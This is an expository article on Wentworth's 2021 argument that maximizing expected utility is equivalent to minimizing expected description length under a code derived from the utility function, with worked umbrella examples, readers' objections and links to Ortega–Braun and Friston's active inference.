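# Wentworth's equivalence of utility maximization and description-length minimization

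## Codes, utilities and optimization before 2021

Expected-utility maximization is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and makes the choice with the highest average utility. Data compression is part of information theory, which measures how many binary digits (bits) it takes to record what happened. In February 2021, the researcher John Wentworth argued that the two problems are equivalent in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Any utility function yields a code in which better outcomes have shorter codewords. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore also minimizes the average number of bits needed to record the outcome in that code.

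Most of the ideas behind the equivalence were already known. The coding theory dates from 1948, and a logarithmic law linking utility to probability was published in 2009.

### Code length, entropy and the price of a wrong code

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible outcome. If a reader must be able to recognize each codeword as soon as it ends, without punctuation between codewords, then short codewords are scarce. For example, if one outcome has the codeword 0, no other codeword may begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. A codeword of two digits rules out a quarter of them, and a codeword of ℓ digits rules out a fraction 2^−ℓ. These fractions cannot add up to more than 1, a limit that Murray (2010), in *Symbol codes*, presents as a budget. It therefore makes sense to give the short codewords to the outcomes that happen often.

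Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, gives an example in which a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 take 1.75 bits per letter on average, while two-digit codewords for all four letters would take 2. Each codeword has exactly log₂(1/p) digits, where p is the probability of the letter. In general, the *code length* of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) under the ideal code for the distribution.

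The rule rarely gives whole-number lengths. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, it gives 0.415 bits for heads and 2 bits for tails, but a codeword can't contain 0.415 of a digit. Encoding many tosses together gets around this. Even encoding them in pairs, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, uses an average of 0.844 bits per toss, close to the ideal of 0.811. Shannon proved that longer blocks can bring the average as close to the ideal as one likes, and that no code can have a lower average. The ideal average is called the *entropy* of the source. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

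Now toss a fair coin, but record the results with the code for the three-in-four coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fair coin landing this way | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability assumed by the code | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Code length | 0.415 bits | 2 bits |

The average cost is ½ × 0.415 + ½ × 2, or about 1.208 bits per toss. This is the *cross-entropy*: the expected code length when outcomes come from one distribution and the code fits another. A code that fitted the fair coin would need only 1 bit. The remaining 0.208 bits are the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the price of having used the wrong code. If p is the distribution that outcomes come from and q the distribution that the code fits, then

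$$\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}}_{\text{cross-entropy}}=\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Murray notes that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same. It is also not symmetric. Recording the three-in-four coin with the fair coin's code wastes 0.189 bits per toss, while recording the fair coin with the three-in-four coin's code wastes 0.208.

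An engineer who compresses data takes p as given and looks for a code, and the best choice is q = p. Wentworth instead holds the code fixed and lets the agent change p. The average code length is then shortest when the source always produces the outcome with the shortest codeword. Under the three-in-four code, a coin that matches the code needs an average of 0.811 bits per toss, while a coin with two heads needs only 0.415, even though its KL divergence from the code's distribution is 0.415 bits and the matching coin's is zero.

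### Expected utility and its free parameters

The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with utility 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (utility 0) and being dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). The expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the person should take it.

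If the utilities are instead 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free and dry, the outcomes keep the same order. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A utility function therefore specifies the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. Being encumbered was halfway between the worst outcome and the best in the first version, but is only a third of the way up in this one.

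Replacing every utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the order of preference among acts. Because the probabilities of an act's outcomes add up to 1, its expected utility becomes a × EU + b, which keeps the acts in the same order. A negative a would reverse every preference. Doubling the original umbrella utilities and adding 3, for example, gives expected utilities of 13 for taking the umbrella and 11 for leaving it. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but both put days in the same order from coldest to hottest.

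This freedom matters for the link with codes because log-probabilities are never positive and the probabilities behind them must sum to 1, while utilities have no such restrictions. Shifting the whole utility scale can make utilities meet both conditions without changing any choice, and converting a utility function into a code depends on this shift.

### Two accounts of optimization

None of this defines what it means to optimize the world. Wentworth started from the rough idea that optimization pushes the world from any of many starting states into a small set of states. He named two writers who had made this idea more precise.

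The older account is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering over the possible states and a way to measure the size of a set of states, which can be counting if the number of states is finite. The score is calculated by dividing the number of states that rank at least as high as the one reached by the total number of states, then taking the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If 8 states out of 1,024 are at least as good as the one reached, the fraction is 1/128 and the score is 7 bits. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, an example from LessWrong's tag page *Optimization*.

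This calculation uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than the next. If the three outcomes are counted equally, both sets of umbrella utilities give the same scores, even though they recommend opposite acts: 1.58 bits for free and dry, 0.58 for encumbered, and 0 for wet. Yudkowsky saw this limit and suggested that, given a full utility function, one could grade a plan instead of grading a result after the fact. The grade would depend on how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

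The same post also links optimization to compression. If thirty coin flips come up in a random-looking order, an observer needs some way to tell whether a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky compared this problem to Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor that favours the hypothesis giving the shortest total message. A statement of a mind's goals and power is justified only if it shortens the description of later events by more than its own length. Yudkowsky thus uses compression to test whether an optimizer is present, while Wentworth treats it as the result of optimization.

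A commenter objected that the measure groups the actual result with everything better, much as a p-value does. If any optimizer would be sure to achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. This objection seems right, and it is a reason not to treat the score itself as evidence of an optimizer. The score still measures how small a target the outcome hit.

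Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization without a preference ordering or a separate optimizer. Flint defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. One of his examples is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, a blueprint and construction materials. Left alone, its contents develop into a house. If someone enters at night, knocks down a few walls and moves the materials, the builders repair the damage the next day and still finish the house. In Wentworth's retelling, the materials are piles of lumber, and someone moves them ten feet to the left. A program that finds the square root of two by successive corrections is also an optimizing system, because it still converges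 on the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate during the run.

Flint's definition excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, because nudging one ball makes them come to rest somewhere else, so there is no target to which they return. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules within a small region. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap too, because the target set is no smaller than the set of starting points and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not return to it.

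Flint says that Yudkowsky identifies optimization by how improbable the final state is, whereas he identifies it by whether the system would still have reached that state after a disturbance. Flint's test applies to a tree, which regrows after someone cuts it down and has no part that optimizes the rest. But the test measures degrees of robustness and doesn't give a single score in bits. It also doesn't specify how to weigh a likely mediocre outcome against an unlikely excellent one, which requires utilities and some reason to connect them with probabilities.

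### Utility as the logarithm of a probability

Two researchers at Cambridge had offered such a reason a decade earlier. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, asked what a measure of desirability would have to look like if it could be read off a probability distribution. They set three requirements:

1. Every event has a real number as its utility, including events conditional on other events.
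2. Utilities add. The utility of coffee and a croissant is that of the coffee plus that of the croissant given that one has already had the coffee.
3. A more probable event has a higher utility than a less probable one.

The logarithm follows quickly. Probabilities of successive events multiply: if each of n events has probability p given the ones before it, all of them together have probability pⁿ. Their utilities must add, so the joint event has n times the utility of a single one. The only increasing functions that turn multiplication into addition in this way are multiples of the logarithm. The 2009 result is accordingly k log P, with k any positive number. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, relaxed the second requirement so that utilities need only add up to a constant, and obtained

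$$U=\alpha\log P+\beta$$

with α positive and β arbitrary. If the logarithm is to base 2, halving an event's probability lowers its utility by α. For the three-in-four coin, heads has a utility about 1.58α above that of tails.

In their 2009 paper, Ortega and Braun also went from desirabilities to probabilities. Given desirabilities d(x), they construct a distribution in which P(x) is proportional to e^(αd(x)), so that the log-probability is αd(x) plus a constant. This α multiplies the desirability, as Wentworth's scale factor later would, while the α in the 2010 formula multiplies the log-probability, so one is the reciprocal of the other. Ortega and Braun state the theorem for any countable set of outcomes with an upper limit on desirability, but the construction fails if infinitely many outcomes are equally desirable, because the sum of e^(αd(x)) is then infinite. It always works for a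 finite set.

The third requirement matters most, and its meaning depends on what P describes. Ortega and Braun take P to be the law of the system's own behaviour. On their reading, which they call teleological, one event is more probable than another because it is more desirable. They wanted to ascribe preferences to systems that have no explicit reward signal. But a coin that lands heads three times in four then counts as preferring heads, because the requirements do not distinguish a preference from a tendency. "Heads or tails" also has the highest utility, above that of heads alone, because it is certain, whereas expected-utility theory would place a gamble between heads and tails somewhere between the two. The formula can therefore supply an ordinary utility function for single outcomes but not for sets of them.

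An agent whose behaviour follows P is also not an expected-utility maximizer. The 2010 paper shows that P maximizes expected utility plus α times entropy, a compromise between good outcomes and randomness. With the utilities held fixed, P concentrates on the best outcome as α shrinks towards zero and approaches a uniform distribution as α grows. This suited the paper's aim of developing a theory of agents that must use resources to find the best option. But an expected-utility maximizer who preferred heads by 1.58α, and could choose the coin, would pick the one with two heads.

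The 2009 paper introduces a second distribution when it couples an agent to an environment. The two together determine what happens, and the agent's expected utility (with k set to 1) is minus the cross-entropy between the distribution of what actually happens and the agent's own distribution, P. This is very nearly Wentworth's formula. However, P covers both how the agent acts and what it expects to observe, and in one example the agent does better by changing its expectations. It predicts a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and as it learns the bias, the KL divergence falls towards zero, leaving only the coin's entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, which it cannot reduce. In Wentworth's version the code stays fixed, so the agent would have to change how the coin lands.

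## The February 2021 post: turning a utility function into a code

Wentworth could hold the code fixed because he used two separate distributions, one for what happens and one for the code. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* has four ingredients:

- The *outcome*, X, is the state of whatever part of the world is at stake.
- The *choice*, θ, is a parameter that affects the outcome, such as an action or a policy.
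- The *outcome model*, M1(θ), is the distribution of outcomes that results from a given choice.
- The *target model*, M2, is a second distribution over the same outcomes, with high probability on the good ones. The code is the ideal code for M2.

Wentworth writes P[X|M] for the probability of X under a model M. The *description length* of a choice is the expected code length of the outcome, when the outcome comes from M1(θ) and the code fits M2:

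$$L(\theta)=\sum_x P[x|M_1(\theta)]\,\log_2\frac{1}{P[x|M_2]}$$

This is the cross-entropy from the coin example. An *optimizer*, in the post's sense, takes a choice θ and returns a choice θ′ with L(θ′) ≤ L(θ). The two description lengths are equal only if θ already had the smallest one possible.

Wentworth illustrates this with Flint's house. If the target model gives high probability to states of the world that contain a house, those states have short codewords and piles of lumber have long ones. Builders who turn the lumber into a house therefore shorten the description. The house has a short codeword only because the target model makes it probable, so it need not be simpler than the lumber in any everyday sense.

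The condition is weaker than expected-utility maximization because any improvement satisfies it, however small. A process could make ever smaller improvements without approaching the minimum and still count as an optimizer, whereas a maximizer reaches the minimum in one step. Wentworth also allows for systems in which no distinct part does the optimizing and θ changes over time, with each value having a shorter description length than the last. He wants the condition to hold from many starting values of θ, which gives it some of the robustness that Flint required.

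In a reply to a reader, Jeffrey Ladish, Wentworth described M1 as an observer's model, or a "God's-eye view". It need not be the optimizer's own model, and he said there may not even be an optimizer to have one. Ortega and Braun's P, by contrast, included what the agent expected to observe.

The post also leaves open how a choice leads to a distribution of outcomes, a point on which decision theories disagree. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence, so M1(θ) is some base model conditioned on θ. Causal decision theory treats it as an intervention, written do(Θ = θ), which changes the effects of the choice but not its causes. In the umbrella problem, the chance of rain was 0.6. Suppose that a glimpse of the sky influences whether the person takes the umbrella, and that it rains on only 30% of the days when they leave it at home. For leaving it, the evidential M1 then gives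 a 0.3 probability of getting wet, and the causal M1 gives 0.6. Either M1 can be used in the formula with the same target model.

### From a code to a utility function and back

We can easily turn a code into a utility function by setting u(X) = log₂ P[X|M2]. Expected utility is then the negative of expected description length, so maximizing one minimizes the other. For example, the code for the three-in-four coin gives heads a utility of −0.415 and tails a utility of −2.

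The other direction relies on the freedom to rescale and shift utilities. Wentworth sets

$$\alpha u(X)+\beta=\ln P[X|M_2],\qquad\text{so that}\qquad P[X|M_2]=e^{\beta}e^{\alpha u(X)}$$

and looks for values of α and β that make this a valid distribution. Exponentials are always positive, so the only remaining requirement is that the probabilities add up to 1. This fixes β:

$$\beta=-\ln\sum_x e^{\alpha u(x)}$$

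The sum is finite if there are finitely many outcomes, an assumption that Leon Lang made explicit when reviewing the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2021.

The first set of umbrella utilities was 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered, and 10 for free and dry. Dividing by 5 gives 0, 1 and 2. If the scale factor α is ln 2, then e^(αu) is 2^u, and the three outcomes have weights of 1, 2 and 4. These add up to 7, so β is −ln 7.

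| Outcome | Utility | Weight | Probability under M2 | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.807 bits |
| Encumbered | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.807 bits |
| Free and dry | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.807 bits |

Each extra unit of utility shortens the codeword by one bit. For any utility function and any positive α, averaging the code lengths gives

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(\ln\sum_x e^{\alpha u(x)}-\alpha\,E[u(X)|M_1(\theta)]\Big)$$

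The first term is the same for every choice, and the second depends on the choice only through its expected utility. In the example, the description length is 2.807 minus the expected utility. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 and a description length of 1.807 bits. Leaving it, with a 0.6 chance of rain, has an expected utility of 0.8 and a description length of 2.007 bits, so the person should take the umbrella, as before. With the evidential figure of 0.3, leaving it would have an expected utility of 1.4 and a description length of 1.407 bits, making it the better choice by both measures.

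The code also preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, unlike Yudkowsky's measure. Subtracting 2 from the second set of umbrella utilities (2, 4 and 8) and dividing by 3 gives 0, 2/3 and 2. With the same α, the code lengths are 2.720, 2.053 and 0.720 bits. The expected code length is now 2.053 bits for taking the umbrella and 1.920 bits for leaving it, so the recommendation reverses, as it did when the utilities were averaged directly.

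### The free scale factor

Nothing in the derivation fixes α. Every positive value gives a target model of its own, and all of these models rank the choices in the same way. Here are three of them for the first set of utilities:

| α | Probability of free and dry under M2 | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ ln 2 | 0.453 | 1.642 bits | 1.742 bits | 0.1 bits |
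| ln 2 | 0.571 | 1.807 bits | 2.007 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 2 ln 2 | 0.762 | 2.392 bits | 2.792 bits | 0.4 bits |

Doubling α doubles the difference in expected description length between any two choices, but doesn't change which is shorter. If α were zero, M2 would be uniform and every choice would have an expected description length of 1.585 bits, so the code would no longer reflect the preferences.

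Wentworth describes the same freedom in terms of the target model. Raising all its probabilities to any positive power and rescaling them to add up to 1 doesn't change the optimizer's behavior. For example, squaring 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 and rescaling gives 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21, the model in the last row.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the equivalence for planning over several time steps. Each step has its own reward function and its own target distribution, proportional to e^(λR), where R is the reward and λ plays the role of α. For any positive λ, the expected total reward is a constant minus 1/λ times the sum of the cross-entropies. The proof repeats the same short calculation for each step.

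This freedom limits one of the benefits that Wentworth saw in the equivalence. He suggested that it gives utility functions built-in meanings, beyond an ordering of preferences, because one can interpret an expected-utility maximizer as trying to make the world look like a particular model. But the preferences don't determine a single model. In the umbrella example, the target probability of ending up free and dry could be anything between 1/3 and 1, depending on α. The preferences do fix the order of the probabilities and the relative sizes of the gaps between their logarithms, but the utilities already contained that information.

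### Entropy and mismatch

Wentworth's next step was to split the description length, like any cross-entropy, into entropy (H) and KL divergence:

$$L(\theta)=H(X|M_1(\theta))+D_{KL}(M_1(\theta)\,\|\,M_2)$$

An expected-utility maximizer therefore makes the outcome more predictable and brings its distribution closer to the target model. Lang compared this to fitting a generative model in reverse. Machine learning usually takes the true distribution as given and adjusts the model to match it, but here the model stays fixed and the agent changes the world.

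The post printed the two distributions in the KL term in the wrong order, as Lang pointed out. The order matters because the reversed divergence is infinite whenever a choice rules out an outcome that M2 allows, as both taking and leaving the umbrella do. Lang also found two missing minus signs. Another reader, XelaP, caught one in the cross-entropy formula, and Wentworth fixed it, though the sentence on the length of a single codeword still had log P instead of −log P. None of these errors affects the argument.

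Adding two more choices to the umbrella example shows how the two terms interact. One guarantees that the person is free and dry. The other is a lottery that draws the outcome from M2, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| Choice | Expected utility | Description length | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and dry for certain | 2 | 0.807 | 0 | 0.807 |
| Lottery that copies M2 | 1.429 | 1.379 | 1.379 | 0 |
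| Taking the umbrella | 1 | 1.807 | 0 | 1.807 |
| Leaving the umbrella | 0.8 | 2.007 | 0.971 | 1.036 |

The description lengths put the four choices in the same order as the expected utilities, but the KL divergences don't. Someone who minimized the KL divergence alone would prefer the lottery to being free and dry for certain, and would leave the umbrella at home.

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares these two objectives in general. It encodes an agent's goals as a "desire distribution", which plays the role of M2. Maximizing the expected log-probability under this distribution is ordinary utility maximization, while minimizing the KL divergence also rewards entropy. In a simulation, the desire distribution had two peaks, and the agent could shape its own distribution of outcomes.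 Maximizing expected log-probability concentrated the outcomes in a spike at the higher peak, while minimizing KL divergence reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

They suggest that the second objective could explain probability matching. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another pays off 10% of the time, people often choose the worse one about 10% of the time, although they would earn more by always choosing the better one. Whether minimizing the KL divergence would produce those proportions depends on the desire distribution, and therefore on α.

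Once the entropy term is dropped, α can no longer be chosen freely. Minimizing the KL divergence is equivalent to maximizing (α/ln 2) × expected utility + entropy, the same sort of compromise as in Ortega and Braun's 2010 paper. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella gives 0.2 more expected utility, while leaving it gives 0.971 bits more entropy. Taking it therefore has the lower KL divergence only if each unit of utility is worth more than about 4.9 bits, which means an α above about 3.4. As α grows, M2 concentrates on the best outcome, and Millidge and colleagues note that the two objectives become identical in the limit of a sharply peaked target.

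*Jon Zero comments on Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* objected that the split is less interesting than it looks. If θ could produce any distribution, the optimizer would choose the best outcome with certainty, so entropy would be zero and there would be no trade-off between the two terms. Wentworth agreed that the split is not that kind of trade-off, but replied that the KL term determines which outcome the optimizer makes certain. Getting wet for certain also has zero entropy, but its KL divergence is 2.807 bits, compared with 0.807 bits for the best outcome.

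### Holding the entropy fixed

If every available choice had the same entropy, minimizing the description length and minimizing the KL divergence would be equivalent. One could then interpret any expected-utility maximizer as choosing θ to make the world look as much as possible like M2. Wentworth found this the most interesting case, and gave thermodynamics as an example of a setting where entropy can't be reduced. Lang goes further in a summary, saying that thermodynamics prevents anyone from influencing the entropy term. But the equivalence requires the entropy to be the same for every choice. A lower limit isn't enough, because an agent that minimized only the KL divergence would still gain by increasing the entropy. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) identify two kinds of environment where the entropy is the same for every choice: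 deterministic ones, and ones where the amount of noise doesn't depend on what the agent does.

For all other cases, Wentworth proposed enlarging X to include the sources of noise. Suppose an agent can choose whether a coin flip or a die roll determines a variable X₀. The coin has 1 bit of entropy and the die has 2.585, so the choice affects the entropy. In the enlarged version, the flip and the roll both happen every time, and X includes both results. The agent decides only which result to copy into X₀. The total entropy is then 3.585 bits for either choice, because X₀ adds no entropy beyond that of the coin and die. The enlarged target model is uniform over the added variables, so they add the same number of bits to the description length of every choice.

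In the umbrella problem, the natural variable to add is the weather, since it rains or stays dry whatever the person does. To compare the lottery with being free and dry for certain, let the draw from M2 always take place, and let the agent choose whether to accept its result or ignore it. The figures for the enlarged models are:

| Choice | Added variable | Description length | Entropy | KL divergence |
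|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the umbrella | Weather | 2.81 | 0.97 | 1.84 |
| Leaving the umbrella | Weather | 3.01 | 0.97 | 2.04 |
| Free and dry, ignoring the draw | Draw from M2 | 2.39 | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| Accepting the draw | Draw from M2 | 2.96 | 1.38 | 1.58 |

Within each pair, the choice with the higher expected utility now has the lower KL divergence. The gaps in KL divergence, 0.20 and 0.57 bits, equal the gaps in expected utility.

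Lang did not fully understand why one can always treat the entropy as constant. Edouard Harris had tried to make the claim precise in an earlier comment by adding an extra variable that is independent of the original outcome under both the outcome model and the target model. The target model is uniform over the extra variable, and the distributions of the original outcome do not change. Wentworth replied that the construction was correct.

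Harris's target model works as intended, but his conditions on the outcome model don't hold the total entropy constant across choices. The entropies of independent variables add up, so if the extra variable is a fair die whatever the choice, the total entropy varies exactly as much as before. The construction works only if the extra variable's distribution changes with the choice to offset that variation. Wentworth's version doesn't need this, because X₀ is a copy of the coin or the die and so isn't independent of them.

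That dependence also changes what it means to make the world look like M2. When the noise has the same distribution whatever the choice, as in Wentworth's version, the enlarged KL divergence splits into three parts:

$$D_{KL}(\text{enlarged})=D_{KL}(X_0\text{ from }M_2)+I(X_0;\text{noise})+\text{constant}$$

Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the noise carries about the original outcome. Accepting the draw makes the first part zero, but the second part is 1.38 bits because the draw determines the outcome. Ignoring the draw makes the first part 0.81 bits and the second zero. If the noise and the choice together determine the outcome, the mutual information equals the outcome's entropy. The KL divergence therefore reintroduces the term that Wentworth wanted to hold fixed.

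In the enlarged target, the outcome follows M2 but doesn't depend on any recorded source of chance. If there are no other sources, no choice can achieve this unless M2 allows only one outcome. An agent can make the original outcome follow M2 exactly by accepting the draw, but it does better by ignoring the draw and being free and dry for certain.

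## What readers found: precedents, unbounded utilities and the size of the target

The umbrella problem has a best outcome, which gets the shortest codeword, but many utility functions have no best outcome. In the comments on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the examples of the number of paperclips and pleasure minus pain. For any state of the world, a better one by these standards is conceivable. Code lengths, however, can't go below zero. Kokotajlo concluded that any target model has some state with the shortest codeword, so an agent that minimizes bits has a best state to aim for, unlike a paperclip maximizer.

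### Utilities with no maximum

Another commenter, Sonata Green, reached the same conclusion by counting. If someone wants as many cubbyholes in a wall as possible, each extra hole must shorten the codeword. Codewords have whole-number lengths, so if a wall with no holes has a 20-digit codeword, at most 20 improvements are possible. Ideal code lengths need not be whole numbers, but endless improvement is still impossible because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If a wall with no holes has an ideal code length of L bits, every better wall has a probability above 2^−L, so there must be fewer than 2^L better walls.

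Utilities with no minimum cause no such trouble. Wentworth pointed out that exponentiating a very negative utility gives a probability close to zero. For example, an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible might have a utility of −n for n clips. If α is ln 2, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, so an outcome with n clips takes n + 1 bits to encode. For an agent that wants more clips, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and their sum is infinite.

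Wentworth's solution was to cap the number of clips and then raise the cap. With a utility of n for n clips and α equal to ln 2, the code lengths are approximately:

| | At most 9 clips | At most 99 clips |
|---|---|---|
| No clips | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| Nine clips | 1 bit | 91 bits |
| As many clips as the cap allows | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Nine clips need 9 bits fewer than none under both caps. As the cap rises, the description lengths grow without limit, but the gap stays at 9 bits. Wentworth therefore proposed keeping only the differences, by choosing a reference outcome, such as no clips, and recording how many more or fewer bits each other outcome needs. He compared this to how information theory handles real numbers. Writing one down exactly takes infinitely many digits, but the digits beyond a given precision add the same length for every number, so they cancel when numbers are compared.

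Rohin Shah's intuition for the growing lengths is that a world with room for more paperclips is bigger, so it takes more bits to describe before optimization, and there are more bits to save. In his illustration, optimization shortens the description from 100 bits to 1 in a world with room for 10 clips, and from 10^101 bits to 1 in a world with room for 10^100. But the size of the world matters mainly because it allows higher utilities. Even in a world with only two states, the worse state takes 1,000 bits to describe if their utilities differ by 1,000 and α is ln 2.

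Keeping only the differences does answer Kokotajlo. The length of n clips relative to no clips is −n bits, which has no minimum. However, no codeword has a negative length, so these numbers no longer describe a code. For a utility function like this one, an outcome's relative length is just its utility with the sign reversed, multiplied by α/ln 2, so minimizing its average is equivalent to maximizing expected utility by definition. Nor can the agent be interpreted as making the world look like M2, because the weights don't form a probability distribution that the world could match.

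### How big is an improvement?

Sonata Green also asked about someone who wants a wall with "greebles", or surface detail. There are many ways to decorate a wall and only one way to leave it blank, so a decorated wall seems to need a longer description. Wentworth replied that the code can give smooth walls even longer codewords. For example, a wall with ten places for a hole has one smooth arrangement and 1,023 with holes. If every wall with holes has a utility one unit higher than the smooth wall, and α is ln 2, each wall with holes gets a codeword of about 10 bits and the smooth wall gets one of about 11.

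A commenter called localdeity raised a different worry, using the example of a world with 2^100 possible states, which takes 100 bits to describe. A random quarter of the states have utility 0, and the rest have utility 1. Specifying one of the good states takes 99.585 bits, so satisfying the preference shortens the description by only 0.415 bits, however much the agent cares about it.

Wentworth considered this "a feature, not a bug". The preference is easy to satisfy, and other agents give up little by satisfying it, which is useful to know when making deals. He added that changes in utility have no absolute size, since multiplying a utility function by 0.00001 leaves the preferences the same, but that compression gives changes a meaningful size.

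That is true of the number of states, but not of description length as the post defines it. The formula for L(θ) implies that

$$\text{bits saved}=\frac{\alpha}{\ln 2}\times\text{expected utility gained}$$

and nothing fixes α. If localdeity's world starts in a random state and ends in a good one, expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1. The code lengths are:

| α | Good state | Bad state | Average for a random state | Bits saved |
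|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 99.81 | 100.81 | 100.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 ln 2 | 99.58 | 109.58 | 102.08 | 2.5 |
| 100 ln 2 | 99.58 | 199.58 | 124.58 | 25 |

So the same improvement can save a quarter of a bit or 25 bits. Multiplying the utilities by 0.00001 without changing α also multiplies the saving by 0.00001, so the scale of description length is as arbitrary as the scale of utility.

Counting states gives 0.415 bits whatever α is. But like Yudkowsky's measure, the count doesn't reflect how much better one state is than another. In a follow-up, localdeity gave half of the good states a utility of 1 and half a utility of 2, and set the bad ones to 0, −100 or −10^100. These three utility functions lead to different choices between gambles, but they rank the states identically and so produce the same counts.

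The count also depends on how one describes the possibilities. Another of localdeity's examples was a person whose net worth could be anything from zero to a trillion dollars. Reaching the maximum scores 39.9 bits if the states are whole dollars and 46.5 bits if they are cents. Continuous quantities have no smallest unit to count. If a square can have sides of up to two metres, squares with sides under one metre occupy half the range of lengths, which is 1 bit, but a quarter of the range of areas, which is 2 bits. Measuring a target's size by probability also requires saying what would have happened without the optimizer, since a finished house is an unlikely arrangement of lumber unless builders are at work.

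Differences in description length avoid this problem. If utility doesn't vary within a dollar, switching from dollars to cents adds 6.6 bits to every codeword and leaves the differences unchanged. Unlike the state count, the number of bits saved doesn't depend on how finely one divides the states, but it does depend on α.

### Bits and effort

Localdeity also objected to Wentworth's claim that a large target is easy to hit. They could type 100 digits of their choice with little effort, which scores 332 bits, but could not easily become a trillionaire, which scores about 40. Their next example, which didn't involve money, was a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. Each goal is one of about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical rocks in the wall, so each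 scores 44 bits, but filling the top row takes the most lifting.

Wentworth answered that energy matters because it is limited and has other uses. If X includes the rest of the world, lifting rocks uses energy that could have been used to shorten the description of something else. This brings effort into the calculation, but only if the utility function covers those other uses. The utility lost by lifting the rocks then depends on how much utility the energy could have produced elsewhere, which the number of ways to arrange the rocks doesn't determine.

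In a last reply, localdeity compared turning one huge stone die with turning 1,000 smaller ones for the same total energy. If each die has six faces and one face must end up on top, the goals score 2.6 and 2,585 bits, so the state count fails as a measure of difficulty even in these simple cases. Localdeity suggested that the idea would work best as a first way of classifying a completely alien utility function.

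### Friston's expected free energy

Wentworth guessed at the end of the post that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had "already said all this". The commenter mattmacdermott showed that this was largely right. In Friston's theory of *active inference*, an agent chooses the policy, π, with the lowest *expected free energy*. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it approximately as

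$$G(\pi)\approx\underbrace{E\big[-\ln\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{description length}}-\underbrace{E\big[D_{KL}(Q(x|o)\,\|\,Q(x|\pi))\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

Here o is what the agent will observe, x is the hidden state of the world, Q is what the agent believes, and p̃ is a distribution representing its preferences. The first term is Wentworth's description length, measured with natural logarithms, where p̃ is the target model and the agent's predictions are the outcome model. MacDermott added that Friston often builds p̃ from a utility function the same way Wentworth builds M2. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) likewise notes that removing the information gain leaves expected utility.

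The information gain can reverse a decision. In the umbrella problem, suppose the hidden state is the weather and the person observes only the outcome. If they carry an umbrella, they end up encumbered in any weather and learn nothing, but if they leave it at home, they find out whether it is raining, a gain of 0.971 bits. The table compares these choices with the guaranteed best outcome and with a lottery that copies M2 and reveals nothing about the weather. All figures are in bits, with α equal to ln 2.

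| Choice | Description length | Information gain | Expected free energy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and dry for certain | 0.807 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Lottery that copies M2 | 1.379 | 0 | 1.379 | 0 |
| Taking the umbrella | 1.807 | 0 | 1.807 | 1.807 |
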